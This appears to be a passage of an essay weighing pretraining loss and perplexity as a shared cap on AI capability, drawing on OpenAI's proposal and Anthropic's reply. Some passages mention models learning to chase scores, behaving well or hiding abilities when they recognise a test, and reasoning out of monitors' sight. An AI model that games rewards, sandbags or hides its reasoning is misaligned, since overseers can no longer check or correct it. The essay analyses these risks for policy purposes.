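Pachocki also had practical reasons. Popular tests stop being useful once models get nearly everything right, whereas loss can keep falling. Developers can also measure loss before the later stages of training, and it may warn them of abilities that nobody is testing for. Du and colleagues found thresholds in loss for some tasks, which gives this some support.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. If both models tokenize code the same way, the later one could be used to compress the same code into 23% less space than GPT-3.5 could.

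Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the recent pace, a successor would reach 0.70, the top of Pachocki's range, in two and a half months.

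Perplexity is a better scale than IQ in one respect, because it has a clear meaning at every value and doesn't depend on how other test-takers did. But it measures how well a model predicts a text, so Pachocki's case for using it as a limit also depends on the claim that abilities appear at predictable points as perplexity falls. In a comment in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

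### People are bad at predicting text

Altman and Brockman want to limit how smart AI becomes "relative to people", so it matters how well people perform. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*. In one experiment, people read part of a text from the web and guessed the next token. In the other, they judged how likely each of two candidates was to be the real next token, and the researchers used these judgments to estimate human perplexity. People did worse in both experiments than even small models such as Ada, the smallest version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold.

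Nobody thought Ada was a superintelligence. It could barely do arithmetic, and its writing often drifted off topic. So superintelligence cannot mean exceeding people on this measure, even by a wide margin.

The comparison is a little unfair to people, who have had little practice at this game. But it also shows that much of the game has little to do with thinking. Someone who understands an article perfectly may have no idea whether its author will write "big" or "large" next, while a model that has read billions of sentences can estimate the odds.

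Averages can also hide improvement on the few words that require reasoning. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a hard piece of reasoning, and that a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it 90%. That could turn a useless assistant into an excellent one, but the loss would fall by only ln(90)/1,000, or about 0.0045, which is eleven days of progress at OpenAI's recent pace. Like any other overall score, perplexity gives some abilities more weight than others. The weights depend on how much each ability helps predict the chosen text, and nobody chose them with danger in mind.

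A lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more correct predictions. Suppose one model always gives the right token a probability of 51%, so its first guess is always right. Another gives the right token 95% nine times in ten, but on the tenth gives it 40% and a wrong token 60%. The second model's perplexity is lower, at 1.15 against 1.96, although its first guess is wrong a tenth of the time. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves more generally that if a compact model of the usual type predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which it has very low perplexity but predicts wrongly.

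Despite these problems, perplexity can still be used to compare AI models with one another. But a limit on perplexity would not be a limit relative to people, because models already score so much better than people that the human score is irrelevant. The part of OpenAI's proposal that ties the limit to people is the monitoring condition, which concerns what they can still understand and check.

Perplexity may be particularly relevant to that condition. Developers currently monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Pachocki gives a successor to this kind of monitoring as an example of a milestone that could justify passing a limit.

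### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer, praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and published Anthropic's own. He agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight and considers loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as a limit.

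Loss is measured after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses what the model learns later. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives these figures for four OpenAI models. The last column is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index.

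| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Don't Worry About the Vase also notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Tracking loss alone would have missed most of the progress of those years.

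This is Kaplan's most damaging objection because it applies even when no one is trying to evade the rule. It is also evidence against using perplexity to measure intelligence, even if perplexity is a useful measure of one stage in making a model.

Kaplan also thinks the measure would be easy to game. Near the end of pretraining, developers usually make progressively smaller adjustments to the model, which lowers its loss. They could change that schedule, or train the model partly on some other objective, and report a worse loss without harming the final product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost almost nothing. To get a worse score on a broad set of ability tests, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor would be more likely to notice the lie.

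Different companies' scores aren't comparable, because the companies test on different code and divide text into tokens differently. Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's code, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's. At face value, these figures would mean that a long-obsolete model is far better than one of today's best. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the score for each token. If two models each need 12 bits for a sentence, but one divides it into four tokens and the other into six, their perplexities are 8 and 4, although they predict the sentence equally well.

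*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes a solution to that problem, which is to add up a model's loss over a whole text and divide it by a common number of tokens. Companies would still need to test their models on the same text, and someone would have to keep that text out of everybody's training data.

Kaplan also objects that the limit might make AI more dangerous. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would probably give smaller models more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated tasks for this, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to chase points instead of doing what people want. Among Anthropic's four latest models, the larger ones had stronger pretraining and behaved better. In automated checks for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the four scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from smallest to largest.

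Kaplan admits that four models from one company are weak evidence for this. The best-behaved of them, Claude Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to notice that it was in a test, which may be why it behaved well. OpenAI also worries that stronger pretraining could lead models to do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring. This helps if a monitor can detect bad behaviour from what a model does, but a better monitor still can't read reasoning that the model didn't write down.

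### One threshold or a list

California and New York already use a single number to decide which AI models to regulate. Their laws apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Anthropic now says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer, including some that were the most capable in the world when they were released. The number of operations, once a fair guide to ability, became a poor one as training methods improved. A limit on loss would become unreliable in a similar way if companies found other ways to produce the same abilities.

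Companies' own safety policies mostly rely on lists of dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers name in advance the abilities that would be intolerably risky without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI tracks three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its o3 model did not reach the "High" threshold in any of them. GPT-5.4 Thinking was the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High ability in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

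The two approaches rest on different assumptions about intelligence. A single threshold works only if dangerous abilities track one number closely enough that a model below the limit is unlikely to have any of them. This is a modest version of the single-scale claim, because it only has to hold among AI models that companies build in similar ways. It can be true even if no scale covers parrots, people and machines. A list of dangerous abilities doesn't assume that abilities go together, so it can restrict a model that is mediocre overall but superb at hacking, while allowing one that is excellent at medicine and otherwise harmless.

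A list of dangerous abilities assumes that people can name those abilities in advance and test for each one. Pachocki doubts this, because the next important abilities are ones "we may not be testing for" today. Several abilities that are each below their thresholds might also be dangerous together. A model that recognises a test might hide what it can do, though this seems less likely if the model has only just learned to predict text. A single measure of general ability offers some protection against all three problems if abilities rise together.

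So the best choice depends on how uneven AI's abilities are. Test scores correlate strongly enough that it makes sense to use a general measure to decide when to examine a model more closely, and then a list to decide what to look for. But the correlations are too weak to show that a model below a given score is safe, especially when two models with nearly equal scores on Epoch's index can differ so much at real work.

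Kaplan proposes something similar. He would keep loss as an early warning and add broad tests of finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Pachocki had also written about limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less than the debate over perplexity suggests.

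Neither a loss limit nor the usual list measures how far AI exceeds people, but this can be measured one field at a time. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, AI shifted opinions by about four points more than coached debaters did, and a rule could cap that lead. But such a cap would require a separate comparison with people in every field that mattered, repeated for each new model.

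Other proposals measure how AI is developed and supervised rather than how intelligent it is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much AI research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, thinks AI's share of the research and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. These measurements are more directly related to people's fear of losing control of a process that moves too fast to correct. A government could, for instance, require a person to approve certain decisions without knowing how intelligent the machine was.

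Any of these rules would need someone to check the figures. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's two essays don't provide for outside checks, and that each company would score itself on private code. Kaplan wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies and test models before release. Both companies have agreed to this in some form. He also supports waiting some days between finishing a new model and using it for AI research, so that the evaluators can test it before it helps build the next one.
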